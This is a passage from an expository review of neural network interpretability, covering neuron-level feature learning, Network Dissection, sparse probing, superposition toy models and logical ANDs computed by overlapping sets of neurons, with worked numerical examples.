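This dependence is easiest to see in the training step itself. Suppose the network with one hidden layer learns by gradient descent on half the squared error. At each step, neuron i's input weights move in proportion to the average over the examples of

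(y − ŷ) · vᵢ · f′(wᵢ·x) · x.

The last three factors involve only the input and neuron i's own weights. The first factor is the error, the difference between the right answer y and the network's answer ŷ. It depends on every neuron because every neuron contributes to ŷ.

Suppose a network of two linear neurons, ŷ = (w₁ + w₂)x, is trained on the task y = 2x, with output weights fixed at 1. Both input weights start at zero. Each training step changes both by the learning rate times (2 − w₁ − w₂)x², so they grow together and stop when each reaches 1. If we train either neuron alone, each step changes its weight by the learning rate times (2 − w)x², and the weight stops at 2. Adding the two separately trained neurons gives 4x, twice the right answer. The table shows the path of one weight when the only training example is x = 1 and the learning rate is 0.1.

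| Steps | Trained together | Trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 1.76 |
| limit | 1 | 2 |

One neuron's starting weight also affects the other's final weight. If w₁ starts at 0.5 and w₂ at zero, equal updates keep the gap between them at 0.5, and they stop at 1.25 and 0.75.

The learning reading is therefore false as a general claim. But a defender could say that the example only shows neurons dividing an amount between them. Both neurons learned that the output grows with x, and each would have learned this alone. The table also shows that the two ways of training barely differ at first. So we still need to find out how long neurons in realistic networks learn nearly independently, and whether their later interaction changes which features they learn or only how strongly they learn them.

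### Early training

If a network starts with very small weights, its output is close to zero, so the error is close to y. Neuron i's update is then proportional to the average of y · vᵢ · f′(wᵢ·x) · x, which involves no other neuron. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2023) analyse this phase in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, for a network that sorts inputs into two classes. They assume that inputs of the same class are positively correlated and inputs of different classes negatively correlated. Under these assumptions, each neuron turns towards the positive or the negative examples, depending on its output weight. They prove an upper bound on how long this takes, after which the loss falls towards zero.

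A neuron's early direction can change later in training. In a small regression example in *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024), the neurons first aligned while the network's output was still close to zero. Those with positive output weights then grew, and by the end of training they pointed in a different direction. The neurons with negative output weights stayed small and had no real effect on the result.

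Neurons can also learn independently later, after the network has fitted its training data. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) derives this for networks with one hidden layer. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer unseen ones correctly. Tian's main example is addition modulo 71, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 71. The network has 2,048 hidden neurons and trains on 40% of the 5,041 possible pairs.

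Tian divides training into three stages. In the first, the hidden neurons stay close to their random starting weights while the output weights learn to fit the training data. Weight decay always leaves a small error in this fit. In a wide layer of random neurons, the error is roughly proportional to the labels, and each neuron's output weights are roughly proportional to the correlation between its activations and the labels. A neuron's training signal is the product of the error and its output weights, so it depends only on the labels and that neuron.

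This begins the second stage, independent feature learning. Each neuron now climbs an "energy function",

E(wᵢ) = ½‖Yᵀf(Xwᵢ)‖²,

where X holds the training inputs and Y the labels, centred so that they average to zero. The energy is high when the neuron's activations line up well with the labels. It has several separate peaks, and Tian treats each peak as a feature that a neuron can learn. For addition with an odd modulus and the nonlinearity f(z) = z², every peak is a wave of a single frequency over the numbers. In this stage something close to the learning reading holds, because a neuron's starting weights determine which peak it climbs, whatever the other neurons do.

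The neurons' independence in this stage depends on the layer being wide enough for the random neurons to be nearly uncorrelated, so a neuron with no layer around it might not learn the same thing. The layer can't be arbitrarily wide either, because the signal to the hidden neurons vanishes in the limit of infinite width and they learn no features.

Independent learning can also be wasteful, because many neurons can learn the same feature. Tian shows in a simplified model that if each neuron has a 1% chance of learning the rarest feature, a layer needs at least 100 neurons on average to learn every feature. Muon, an optimiser that strengthens underrepresented directions in the weight updates, lowers this number in the model by steering neurons away from features that others have learned.

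### When neurons begin to interact

In the third stage, the hidden neurons have moved far enough from their random start that the approximations behind their independence fail. Tian proves that neurons with similar activations then tend to push each other apart. Tian also proves, for group arithmetic tasks such as modular addition and with the squaring nonlinearity, that once the layer has learned some of the features, the energy function changes so that only the missing ones still have peaks. A neuron that would have learned one frequency by itself may therefore learn another because other neurons have already learned the first. This answers the defender of the learning reading, because the interaction changes which feature a neuron learns.

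It is less certain how strong these effects are in practice. Xu (2026), in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, repeated Tian's experiment and tested the rule behind the first result, which gives the sign of the interaction between two neurons. Among the 200 most similar pairs, agreement with the rule rose from 86.5% after 50 passes through the training data to 98.5% after 300. This is weaker support than it seems, because the rule follows from the algebra of matrix inverses and should hold for every pair at any time. The remaining disagreement therefore probably comes from numerical error, and a higher score doesn't mean stronger repulsion.

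In a more informative measurement, Xu found that the median similarity of the 200 most similar pairs of neurons rose from 0.20 to 0.64 over the same period. If these neurons repelled each other, the repulsion did not keep them from growing more alike. But these pairs are a tiny fraction of about two million, and Tian's own measurements suggest that most neurons remained nearly uncorrelated throughout training.

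Other researchers have begun to use the three stages. For example, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) organises its analysis of modular addition around them. But Tian's detailed results concern networks with one hidden layer and arithmetic tasks. Tian extends the first two stages to deeper networks, but leaves a full analysis of the interactive stage in those networks to future work.

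### Wide networks and pooled narrow ones

A more direct test is to train parts of a layer separately, pool the features they learn, and compare these with the features of a layer trained as a whole. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?*, Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024) did this with entire narrow networks instead of single neurons. They used two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and a small transformer that judges how two sentences relate. For each, they trained narrower versions from different random starting points and pooled enough of them to have at least as many parameters as the wide original.

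Here a feature is the activation of one neuron in the last hidden layer across a set of inputs. Duzgun and colleagues measured how well linear combinations of features pooled from several narrower networks could reproduce each feature of a wide network. Two wide networks that start from different weights also differ, so the researchers used the error of one in reproducing the other as a baseline. Pools of half-width networks came close to this baseline, but pools of networks with an eighth or a sixteenth of the width did much worse. The wide network couldn't fully reproduce the features of these very narrow networks either. There was no comparable gap before training, so training must have produced it.

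Some of the missing features were useful. A linear classifier was less accurate on the pooled features than on the wide network's features, and it improved when given the part of the wide network's features that the pooled features did not reproduce. Adding the narrow networks' unmatched part to the wide network's features did not improve accuracy.

Duzgun and colleagues offer an explanation based on an artificial task. Each input contains five signals, s₁ to s₅, each equal to 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of s₁ + s₂ + s₃s₄s₅. A network that has learned only s₁ can predict the label correctly 75% of the time. But s₃ and s₄ don't help predict the label without s₅, because the product s₃s₄s₅ could still be either 1 or −1. A network has to learn these three signals together to benefit from any of them.

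They trained 300 networks with 100 first-layer neurons each and pooled them. The pool reached 74% accuracy on new examples, about the best possible using only s₁ and s₂. One network with 30,000 first-layer neurons reached 100%. In the narrow networks, only a few neurons responded to each of the last three signals at the start. Weight decay silenced these neurons before the network had learned to combine the signals, and they could hardly recover afterward. The wide network started with many more such neurons, so enough survived. A pool of three networks with 10,000 first-layer neurons each also reached 100%, so it wasn't necessary to train all 30,000 together.

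This is strong evidence against the learning reading for features that are useful only in combination, but it isn't an exact test of that reading. The narrow networks did not start from the same weights as the corresponding parts of the wide one, and the researchers designed the artificial network so that neurons would rarely respond to a signal at the start. They also demonstrate the mechanism only by experiment, without a proof.

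After training, each of the five signals had at least one neuron in the wide network whose weights closely matched it. So the inventory reading can hold for these signals even though the learning reading fails. Someone who inspected the first layer neuron by neuron would find all five signals, including the three that none of the narrow networks learned.

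## What inspecting neurons one at a time has shown

In the artificial task with five signals, the inventory reading was easy to check because the researchers had put the signals there. When a network learns from photographs or text, nobody has a full list of a layer's features to check against. Researchers can still note what makes each neuron respond and pool the results into a list of the neurons' features. This can establish that some neurons carry a feature people can name, but not that the list is complete, because the search misses any feature that no single neuron carries.

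The main studies that inspected neurons one at a time appeared between 2013 and 2023. They used networks much smaller than today's, and they came before Arora and colleagues, among others, compared neurons with learned dictionaries in 2026.

### Matching neurons to a list of concepts

The most systematic early survey was *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which covered convolutional image classifiers. A convolutional neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image, so its response is a map with high values wherever the image contains what the neuron responds to. Feucht and Bau note in *Neuron Interpretation* (2024) that some researchers call this map a channel and reserve "neuron" for a single position in it. Most of the literature they discuss counts the whole map as one neuron, or "unit".

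Bau and colleagues collected images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of all positions. They then divided the area where the region above this threshold overlapped a concept's labelled region by the area that at least one of the two regions covered, summing both areas over all the relevant images. If this ratio, the intersection over union (IoU), was above 0.04, the unit counted as a detector of the concept.

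An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. Suppose a concept fills 2% of the image area and a unit highlights 0.5%. They need to overlap on only about 0.1% of the area to reach the threshold, so four-fifths of what the unit highlights can be something else. This overlap is still nearly ten times what would be expected by chance, so the unit does carry information about the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

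When a neuron passed the threshold for several concepts, the researchers kept only the best match. They then counted the distinct concepts in the layer, so ten dog detectors counted as one. This number of "unique detectors" is the size of the pooled list in the inventory reading when each neuron contributes at most one entry, so it doesn't show whether a neuron is polysemantic. In one classifier, a neuron responded to both white ellipsoids and jets, but it could add only one concept to the count.

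*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports how human raters checked the labels. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, here trained to recognise scenes, the raters accepted a written description for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. Of these, 114 responded to objects and the rest to textures, scenes, parts, colours or materials. The other 62 units, about a quarter of the layer, had no accepted description. Automatic labels had lower approval rates than human ones, at 71% against 91% in this layer and 37% against 82% in the first, partly because a unit can't score well if its concept is missing from the list of 1,197 concepts.

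A network can learn such detectors without training on labels for the concept. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) found units that matched "tree" in a network that classified scenes and in one that generated pictures of them, although neither had trained on tree labels. Feucht and Bau describe how switching off twenty tree units in a generator removed more than half of the tree pixels from its pictures. Many neurons therefore represented trees, which the inventory reading allows.

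### What rotation does to the count

Bau and colleagues tested whether single units were special by applying a random rotation to the 256 activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which turned each coordinate into a mixture of all the units. The number of distinct detectors fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet and found a clear drop in both.

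A rotation loses no information because it is reversible. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed that a network could still use a rotated layer. When they retrained the layers above it, accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after retraining without the rotation.

This is good evidence that single neurons are better units than random mixtures, and Godfrey and colleagues later used a similar test to trace the effect to the nonlinearity. But it is also a reason not to assume the inventory reading. The rotated layer still represents every concept that the original did, yet the pooled list of concepts its coordinates detect lacks at least four-fifths of those on the original list. So a layer can evidently represent a concept that none of its coordinates detects. We can't tell from this test how often that happens before rotation, because the test doesn't compare the neurons' list with everything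 the layer represents. Bau and colleagues remark that a concept often aligns with a combination of several units.

### Random directions that looked meaningful

Four years earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had concluded that single neurons were no more interpretable than random directions. In a classifier of handwritten digits, they found the test images that most activated individual neurons, then ranked the same images by a random weighted sum of the layer's activations. The top images for a given neuron or random direction resembled one another. For example, one neuron's top images shared a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction's shared a loop at the lower left. They had the same impression when they tested AlexNet on photographs, and suggested that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations.

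The two results are compatible, because Szegedy and colleagues judged a few top images by eye, while Bau and colleagues scored each unit over a whole dataset. The small layer with three neurons shows how top examples can mislead. The arbitrary direction 0.7h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 0.1h₃ gives 1.2 for an animal word, 0.8 for a number and 0.6 for a French word. Its top examples are all animal words, so it looks like an animal detector, even though it responds two-thirds as strongly to numbers. Almost any direction in this layer has a single kind of word at the top. Neuron 1 responds equally to animal words and numbers, so it would look less pure than a random direction.

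In one case Zhou and colleagues found, the mixture of units that best matched "head" after rotation had top images that looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. Szegedy and colleagues had cautioned that their own analysis did not explain how a direction behaves on inputs other than its top images.

The studies also had different aims, since the 2013 one tested whether random directions can be interpretable and the later one measured how often they are. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes experience consistent with both results, as random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did. So the 2013 finding doesn't show that neurons are arbitrary units, and the later one shows only that neurons are interpretable more often than random directions.

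### Neurons in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues examined fewer neurons in more depth. Their strongest example is a family of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

Seven arguments support this description. Adjusting an image of noise to activate one of these neurons produced a curve. Photographs that strongly activated the neuron contained curves at the expected angle. Artificial curves activated it too, but straight lines and sharp corners activated it only weakly. When a photograph was rotated, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation began to fire. The other three arguments concern the weights. The incoming weights implement a recognisable way of detecting curves, later neurons use the output to detect shapes such as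 circles and spirals, and a set of weights written by hand largely reproduced the original neurons' behaviour.

This is far better evidence than a row of top images, but Olah and colleagues say it doesn't fully rule out that some other, rare kind of image also activates the neurons.

Close inspection also revealed features nobody had thought to look for. Some neurons respond when one side of their field of view contains fine detail and the other side is smooth, which helps find the edge of an object against a blurred background. A survey based on a fixed list of everyday concepts would probably miss such features.

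InceptionV1 also contains the neuron that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Olah and colleagues described it that way three years after *Feature Visualization* described it as responding to cats, foxes and cars, with no mention of legs. If the list of features for one closely studied neuron can change, a list for a whole layer is unlikely to be final.

A single optimised image may show only one of the things a neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimised several images at once and rewarded differences between them. For one neuron, the single image suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads, but the varied images suggested a detector for dog fur. The neuron was also activated by a photograph of a spoon similar to the fur in texture and colour.

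*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that hidden neurons in the fully connected layers of an image classifier tended to respond to a variety of concepts. For one neuron, optimisation kept producing a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

### Text patterns that activate MLP neurons

For language models, the closest equivalent is the annotation study by Geva and colleagues, who sampled ten neurons from each layer of the model. For each neuron, they found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that activated it most. A graduate student in language processing then described any pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25.

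Neurons in the first nine layers responded mostly to patterns of wording, and neurons in later layers mostly to patterns of topic. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", one in layer 13 to text ending partway through a range of times, and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. A test on 1,600 neurons supported this difference, because removing the last word of the text reduced activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

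The finding that every neuron had a pattern is weaker than it sounds. A pattern had to appear in only three of a neuron's top 25 examples, and only one person annotated each neuron, so we don't know whether others would have agreed. Between 20% and 35% of the sentence beginnings fitted no pattern. The study also didn't compare neurons with random directions, a comparison that is important given Szegedy and colleagues' result. A typical input activates at least a tenth of a layer's neurons, so the average neuron must be active on at least a tenth of inputs, and its top 25 examples are a tiny and unusual part of those.

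### Sparse probing

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, started from features and looked for the neurons that carried them. They tested more than 100 features, such as the language of a text, parts of speech and facts about people, in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each feature they trained sparse probes, simple classifiers that predict whether the feature is present from the activations of at most k neurons in a layer. If a probe works well with k = 1, one neuron may be enough to identify the feature; if it needs a larger k, several neurons may carry the feature together.

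Each probe's score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision, the share of the probe's detections that are correct, and R is recall, the share of true cases it detects.

Some features appeared to have dedicated neurons, mostly in the middle layers. One neuron responded to the word "return" in code written in Go, but not in other programming languages. Others responded to French text. Setting one French neuron to zero in the smallest model increased the model's prediction error on French text by an average of 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons compared with 12,000 in the smallest, the increase was only 0.2%.

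The early layers looked very different. Gurnee and colleagues searched them for neurons that detected 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of their separate words. Many neurons distinguished a term almost perfectly from other pairs containing one of its words, but on a wider range of text they also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The researchers selected three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security". Some other phrases activated these neurons even more strongly, but those phrases mostly differed from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else.

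This result from a real model is close to a direct counterexample to the inventory reading. The layer separates the term from other text, but none of the three neurons does so alone. Another neuron in the layer might, but the search for single neurons found only mixed ones.

A probe may need several neurons even for a feature that isn't spread in this way. A probe for "athlete" may need several because each covers a different sport, in which case usually only one of them is active for a given person. A probe for "living female footballer" might combine three neurons that separately represent being alive, being female and playing football. The footballer example counts against the inventory reading only if the combination is a feature in its own right.

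### Responses that top examples and scores hide

A neuron's top examples can be misleading. One of the neurons that responds to "prime factors" also has many other triggers, but when Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on 10 billion tokens (words or word fragments), 16 of the neuron's top 20 examples came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who saw only those examples would probably call it a German-word neuron.

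Scores on a chosen dataset can mislead too. One neuron identified titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of its other activations were on section headings.

This can happen because titles are much rarer in ordinary text than in a test set. Suppose a neuron fires on every title token and on 1% of other tokens. In a test with 1,000 of each, it makes 1,000 correct detections and 10 false ones, for an F1 of 0.995. If one token in 200 of ordinary text belongs to a title, the neuron makes 100 correct detections and about 199 false ones in 20,000 tokens, so titles account for only about a third of its activations.

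For the same reason, it is hard to prove that a neuron is monosemantic. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, so a researcher has to decide whether those names count as French, then search billions of tokens for rare exceptions. Gurnee and colleagues believed their context neurons were monosemantic but said they could not prove it conclusively.

### Narrow and wide layers

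In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) compared single neurons with directions of the whole layer. They trained two convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits, one with 20 neurons in its last hidden layer and one with 2,048. Both classified 99.0% of the test images correctly.

To visualise the directions, they recorded the layer's activations on every training image and arranged these vectors on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They divided the map into a 15-by-15 grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and rescaled the averages. For each cell, they then optimised an image until its activations pointed in the same direction as the average, which produced what is called an activation atlas. They visualised single neurons in the same way, except that the target had one randomly chosen neuron active and the others at zero.

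In the narrow network, the images for single neurons were about as easy to interpret as those in the atlas. In the wide network, the single-neuron images were not interpretable, but the atlas showed clear digits. Unlike the narrow network's atlas, it also had separate groups for 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossbar.

The pattern was similar in two other tests. When the training digits were shifted sideways by varying amounts, the wide layer's map arranged each digit in a ring, ordered by the size of the shift. The narrow layer's map had no such structure, although the two networks had similar accuracy (96.8% and 96.0%). The third test used small photographs in ten classes and networks of width 64 and 2,048, with the other layers scaled to match. The wide network's atlas separated cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced. Its accuracy was 82%, against 83%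 for the narrow network, so it didn't need these distinctions to do its task.

An atlas made from an untrained network was not interpretable, which suggests that the directions come from training. Gilboa and Gur-Ari also tested whether the extra information was usable. They trained networks of different widths to sort photographs into aquatic mammals, fish and flowers, then retrained only the last layer to distinguish finer classes, such as dolphins and otters. Width hardly affected accuracy on the original task, but wider networks were more accurate on the new one.

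They concluded that the wide layer stores information in a distributed way. They found that its activations were not sparse, and saw no sign of a small group of neurons that responded to natural-looking images. If they are right, this layer's learned features do not equal the sum of its neurons' features, because the layer separates closed 4s from open ones but no single neuron has a recognisable feature.

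The study's design weakens this conclusion. The researchers judged the images by eye and looked at a random sample of neurons. More importantly, the target for a single neuron in the wide network requires an image that activates that neuron and leaves the other 2,047 silent. Real digits activate many neurons at once, so the image is likely to look strange even if the neuron responds to a recognisable kind of digit. In the narrow network, only 19 neurons have to stay silent. The atlas targets, by contrast, are averages over real images, which makes realistic results easier to get. Ranking real images by each neuron's activation would have been a fairer test.

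An experiment by Bau and colleagues also suggests that width alone doesn't make neurons uninterpretable. When they widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, the number of distinct detectors rose, but it rose little more at 1,024 or 2,048. They scored the units on real photographs, and their network had to distinguish 365 kinds of scene instead of ten classes, so additional detectors may have been more useful.

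## Superposition in small networks with known features

Elhage and colleagues had no complete list of features to work from, so they generated synthetic data with features they chose themselves. This let them count how many features a small network kept after training and see how it stored each one.

### The experiment

Each input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero, or "off", with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a hidden layer with m coordinates, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

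h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of the matrix W, written wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. If several features are on, h is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To estimate feature i, the network takes the dot product of h and wᵢ, adds a bias and applies the ReLU. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over the features, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, so errors on important features add more to the loss.

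In one version, 20 features had to pass through 5 hidden coordinates, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear network, which lacked the final ReLU. It always kept the five most important features, gave them perpendicular directions and dropped the other 15. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was on in every input. But when features were sparser, it kept more than five, with overlapping directions. The less important features overlapped first, in pairs with opposite directions, and other arrangements appeared as sparsity increased.

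### Three features in two dimensions

One of these arrangements is small enough to work through by hand. It stores three features in two hidden coordinates, using directions 120 degrees apart: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.866). The dot product of any two is −0.5. In the table, the bias is zero and every active feature has the value 1.

| Features on | h | Estimates before the ReLU | Estimates after the ReLU |
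|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.866) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.866) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only feature 2 is on, the network recovers it exactly, because its interference with the other two estimates is negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. When two features are on, they interfere with each other, and the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are on, their directions cancel, so h is the same as when none are on. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, no decoder can tell these two inputs apart.

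The output reading still holds here, because the estimates before the ReLU are an exact sum over the two coordinates, h₁·(1, −0.5, −0.5) + h₂·(0, 0.866, −0.866). For feature 2, the two terms are (−0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0, 0.75, −0.75), which add up to (−0.5, 1, −0.5).

The inventory reading does worse. The first coordinate is −0.5 for both feature 2 and feature 3, so it identifies neither. The second coordinate is 0.866 for feature 2 and −0.866 for feature 3, so it distinguishes them when only one feature is on. When both are on, it is 0, the same as for an empty input, although the layer as a whole still recovers both at half strength. For inputs with up to two active features, a list compiled one coordinate at a time therefore contains only feature 1, whereas the layer represents all three.

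The problem remains whichever axes we choose for the hidden layer. If a layer stores two features in perpendicular directions, we can always rotate the axes until each feature has its own coordinate, but no rotation can do this for three features in two dimensions. This matters because one could object that these coordinates aren't really neurons. The hidden layer has no nonlinearity of its own, so its axes are arbitrary, and its values can be negative, which a ReLU neuron's activation can't be.

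The same thing can happen with ReLU neurons. Suppose h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₃) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃), and a later layer estimates the three features as ReLU(h₁ − h₂), ReLU(h₂ − h₁) and ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). If exactly one feature is on, with the value 1, all three estimates are correct. But neuron 1 has the same activation for features 1 and 3, and neuron 2 has the same activation for features 2 and 3, so neither neuron's activation alone shows which of its two features is on. The drawback is that features 1 and 2 together produce the same activations as feature 3 alone.

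### When overlapping directions pay off

Storing three features in two dimensions is worthwhile if the network rarely has to deal with several at once. Suppose each feature is on with probability p, always with the value 1, and all three are equally important. A network that stores two of them perfectly and ignores the third has an average squared error of p. The triangle makes errors only when two or three features are on. The total squared error is 0.5 for two features and 3 for all three, so the average is

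3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

For p = 0.05, the triangle's average error is about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for the network that ignores a feature. The triangle has the lower error until p reaches about 0.46. Without the ReLU, even a single active feature would cause an error of 0.5, as the estimates (−0.5, 1, −0.5) show. For rare features, the average error would then be about 1.5p, which is worse than ignoring one feature, so only the ReLU network used superposition.

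Elhage and colleagues mapped the transition for two features and one hidden coordinate. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the probability that a feature was on from 1 to 0.01, and trained ten networks at each setting. In the trained networks, the second feature either was not represented, took the whole coordinate, or shared it with the first by pointing in the opposite direction. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp. Calculating the error for each arrangement gives similar boundaries, which are sharp because the best arrangement changes where two of the error curves cross.

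In a larger network, with up to 400 equally important features and 30 hidden coordinates, they measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. For a feature in the triangle, this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The trained features clustered at a few such fractions, including 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this neat geometry is partly peculiar to their model. It also depended on the features being alike. When they made one of the five features in a pentagon rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the rare feature.

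### Computing with shared neurons

So far the network has only copied its input. A layer in a working network also computes new features from old ones, using neurons with a nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs, using fewer hidden ReLU neurons than inputs. Separate circuits would need two neurons per input, one for positive values and one for negative values. With sparse inputs, the trained network used the same neurons for several inputs. When a neuron wrongly raised an unrelated output, another neuron pushed that output below zero, and the final ReLU removed the negative value.

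*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a harder task, computing the logical AND of every pair of m binary features. A single neuron can compute one AND, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. But using one neuron per pair would require m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features.

The construction gives each neuron a random subset of the features, with input weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so the neuron is active whenever at least two features in its subset are on. The AND of two features is read off by averaging the activations of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

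Suppose that 50 neurons have both feature 1 and feature 2 in their subsets. If only these two features are on, all 50 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If only features 1 and 5 are on instead, the only active neurons among the 50 are those that also have feature 5. If there are three of them, the average is 3/50 = 0.06, which is easy to distinguish from 1. A neuron whose subset has more than two features can't identify any pair, because it fires for all the pairs in its subset. Yet every pair can be read from the layer as a whole, so the features of a layer of genuine neurons don't always equal the sum of its neurons' features.

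The paper's abstract gives the number of neurons as roughly m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the features are already in superposition when they reach the layer. The theorem for that case gives a smaller number, about √m/ε², where ε is the largest error allowed in a readout. If each feature has its own input, the number grows only as a power of log m. The abstract's m^(2/3) does, however, match the result for deep networks, in which layers of d neurons can emulate logical circuits about d^1.5 gates wide, provided that extra layers in between clean up the accumulated errors.

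These results describe how the number of neurons grows as m becomes very large, so we can infer little from them about networks of realistic size. For inputs that aren't in superposition, the bound is proportional to (log m)⁸/ε². Shi and colleagues calculate that, with logarithms to base 2, (log m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. Dividing by ε² for an allowed error of 0.1 raises this to 2.5 trillion, which is more than the 500 billion neurons needed for one neuron per pair.

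In the same paper, Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights also makes all the ANDs readable, if the readout is chosen according to the signs of the weights. If a layer's features include everything that a suitable readout can recover, an untrained layer already has an enormous number of them. Showing that a layer has learned a feature therefore takes more evidence than readability, for example that training made the feature easier to read or that the rest of the network uses it.

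### Features as sets of neurons

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* presents evidence that training sometimes finds similar ones. The paper's theory, feature channel coding, treats a feature as a set of neurons, called its code. For instance, a network can compute x₃ AND x₆ by connecting both inputs to the same two neurons with weights of 1 and giving each neuron a bias of −1. Both neurons then compute ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), and a later layer can read the result from the two together. Codes for different ANDs can share some neurons, but not too many.

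The researchers divided 16 inputs into eight pairs and trained a network with 16 hidden neurons to detect whether both inputs in any pair were on. Among the neurons with positive output weights, the two inputs in a pair had almost identical weights, which revealed which neurons made up the pair's code. The code for inputs 3 and 11 consisted of neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, while the code for inputs 9 and 13 consisted of neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14.

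Neuron 4 belongs to the codes of four pairs. It activates about as strongly for inputs 3 and 11, which form a genuine pair, as for inputs 3 and 4, which belong to different pairs. The network distinguishes the two cases by combining neurons. Inputs 3 and 11 share six neurons, while inputs 3 and 4 share only neurons 0 and 4. Inputs 3 and 4 also activate neuron 3, whose negative output weight counteracts the weak signal from neurons 0 and 4. For the genuine pair, neuron 3's input weights have opposite signs and largely cancel.

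The researchers could also recover the pairs without running the network. For each input, they took the absolute values of its weights to all the hidden neurons and looked for the input with the most similar set of values. In networks trained on enough examples, this almost always recovered every pair. The layer's weights together therefore contain a precise description of what it has learned. A description of neuron 4 alone would only list four pairs, without explaining how the network distinguishes them from false ones.

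This network had two neurons for every AND, enough for each AND to have its own, so it wasn't in superposition. The paper suggests that training produces overlapping codes because they far outnumber non-overlapping ones.

A further experiment tested what happens as the features outnumber the neurons. The networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, and each feature was now an AND of four inputs. Training errors began to appear once there were about as many ANDs as neurons, far fewer than the theoretical constructions allow. But about half the neurons had negative output weights, so the ANDs already outnumbered the neurons that formed their codes by roughly two to one. The limit also applies only to this way of training and to a demanding test, in which the negative examples had three of the four required inputs on.

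### How many features a layer can hold

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) derive limits for a layer with d coordinates, which they call neurons. They assume that the activation vector is the sum of one vector per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value. The values lie between −1 and 1, and at most k of the m features are non-zero at a time. The readout must recover every feature's value with an error below ε on every such input.

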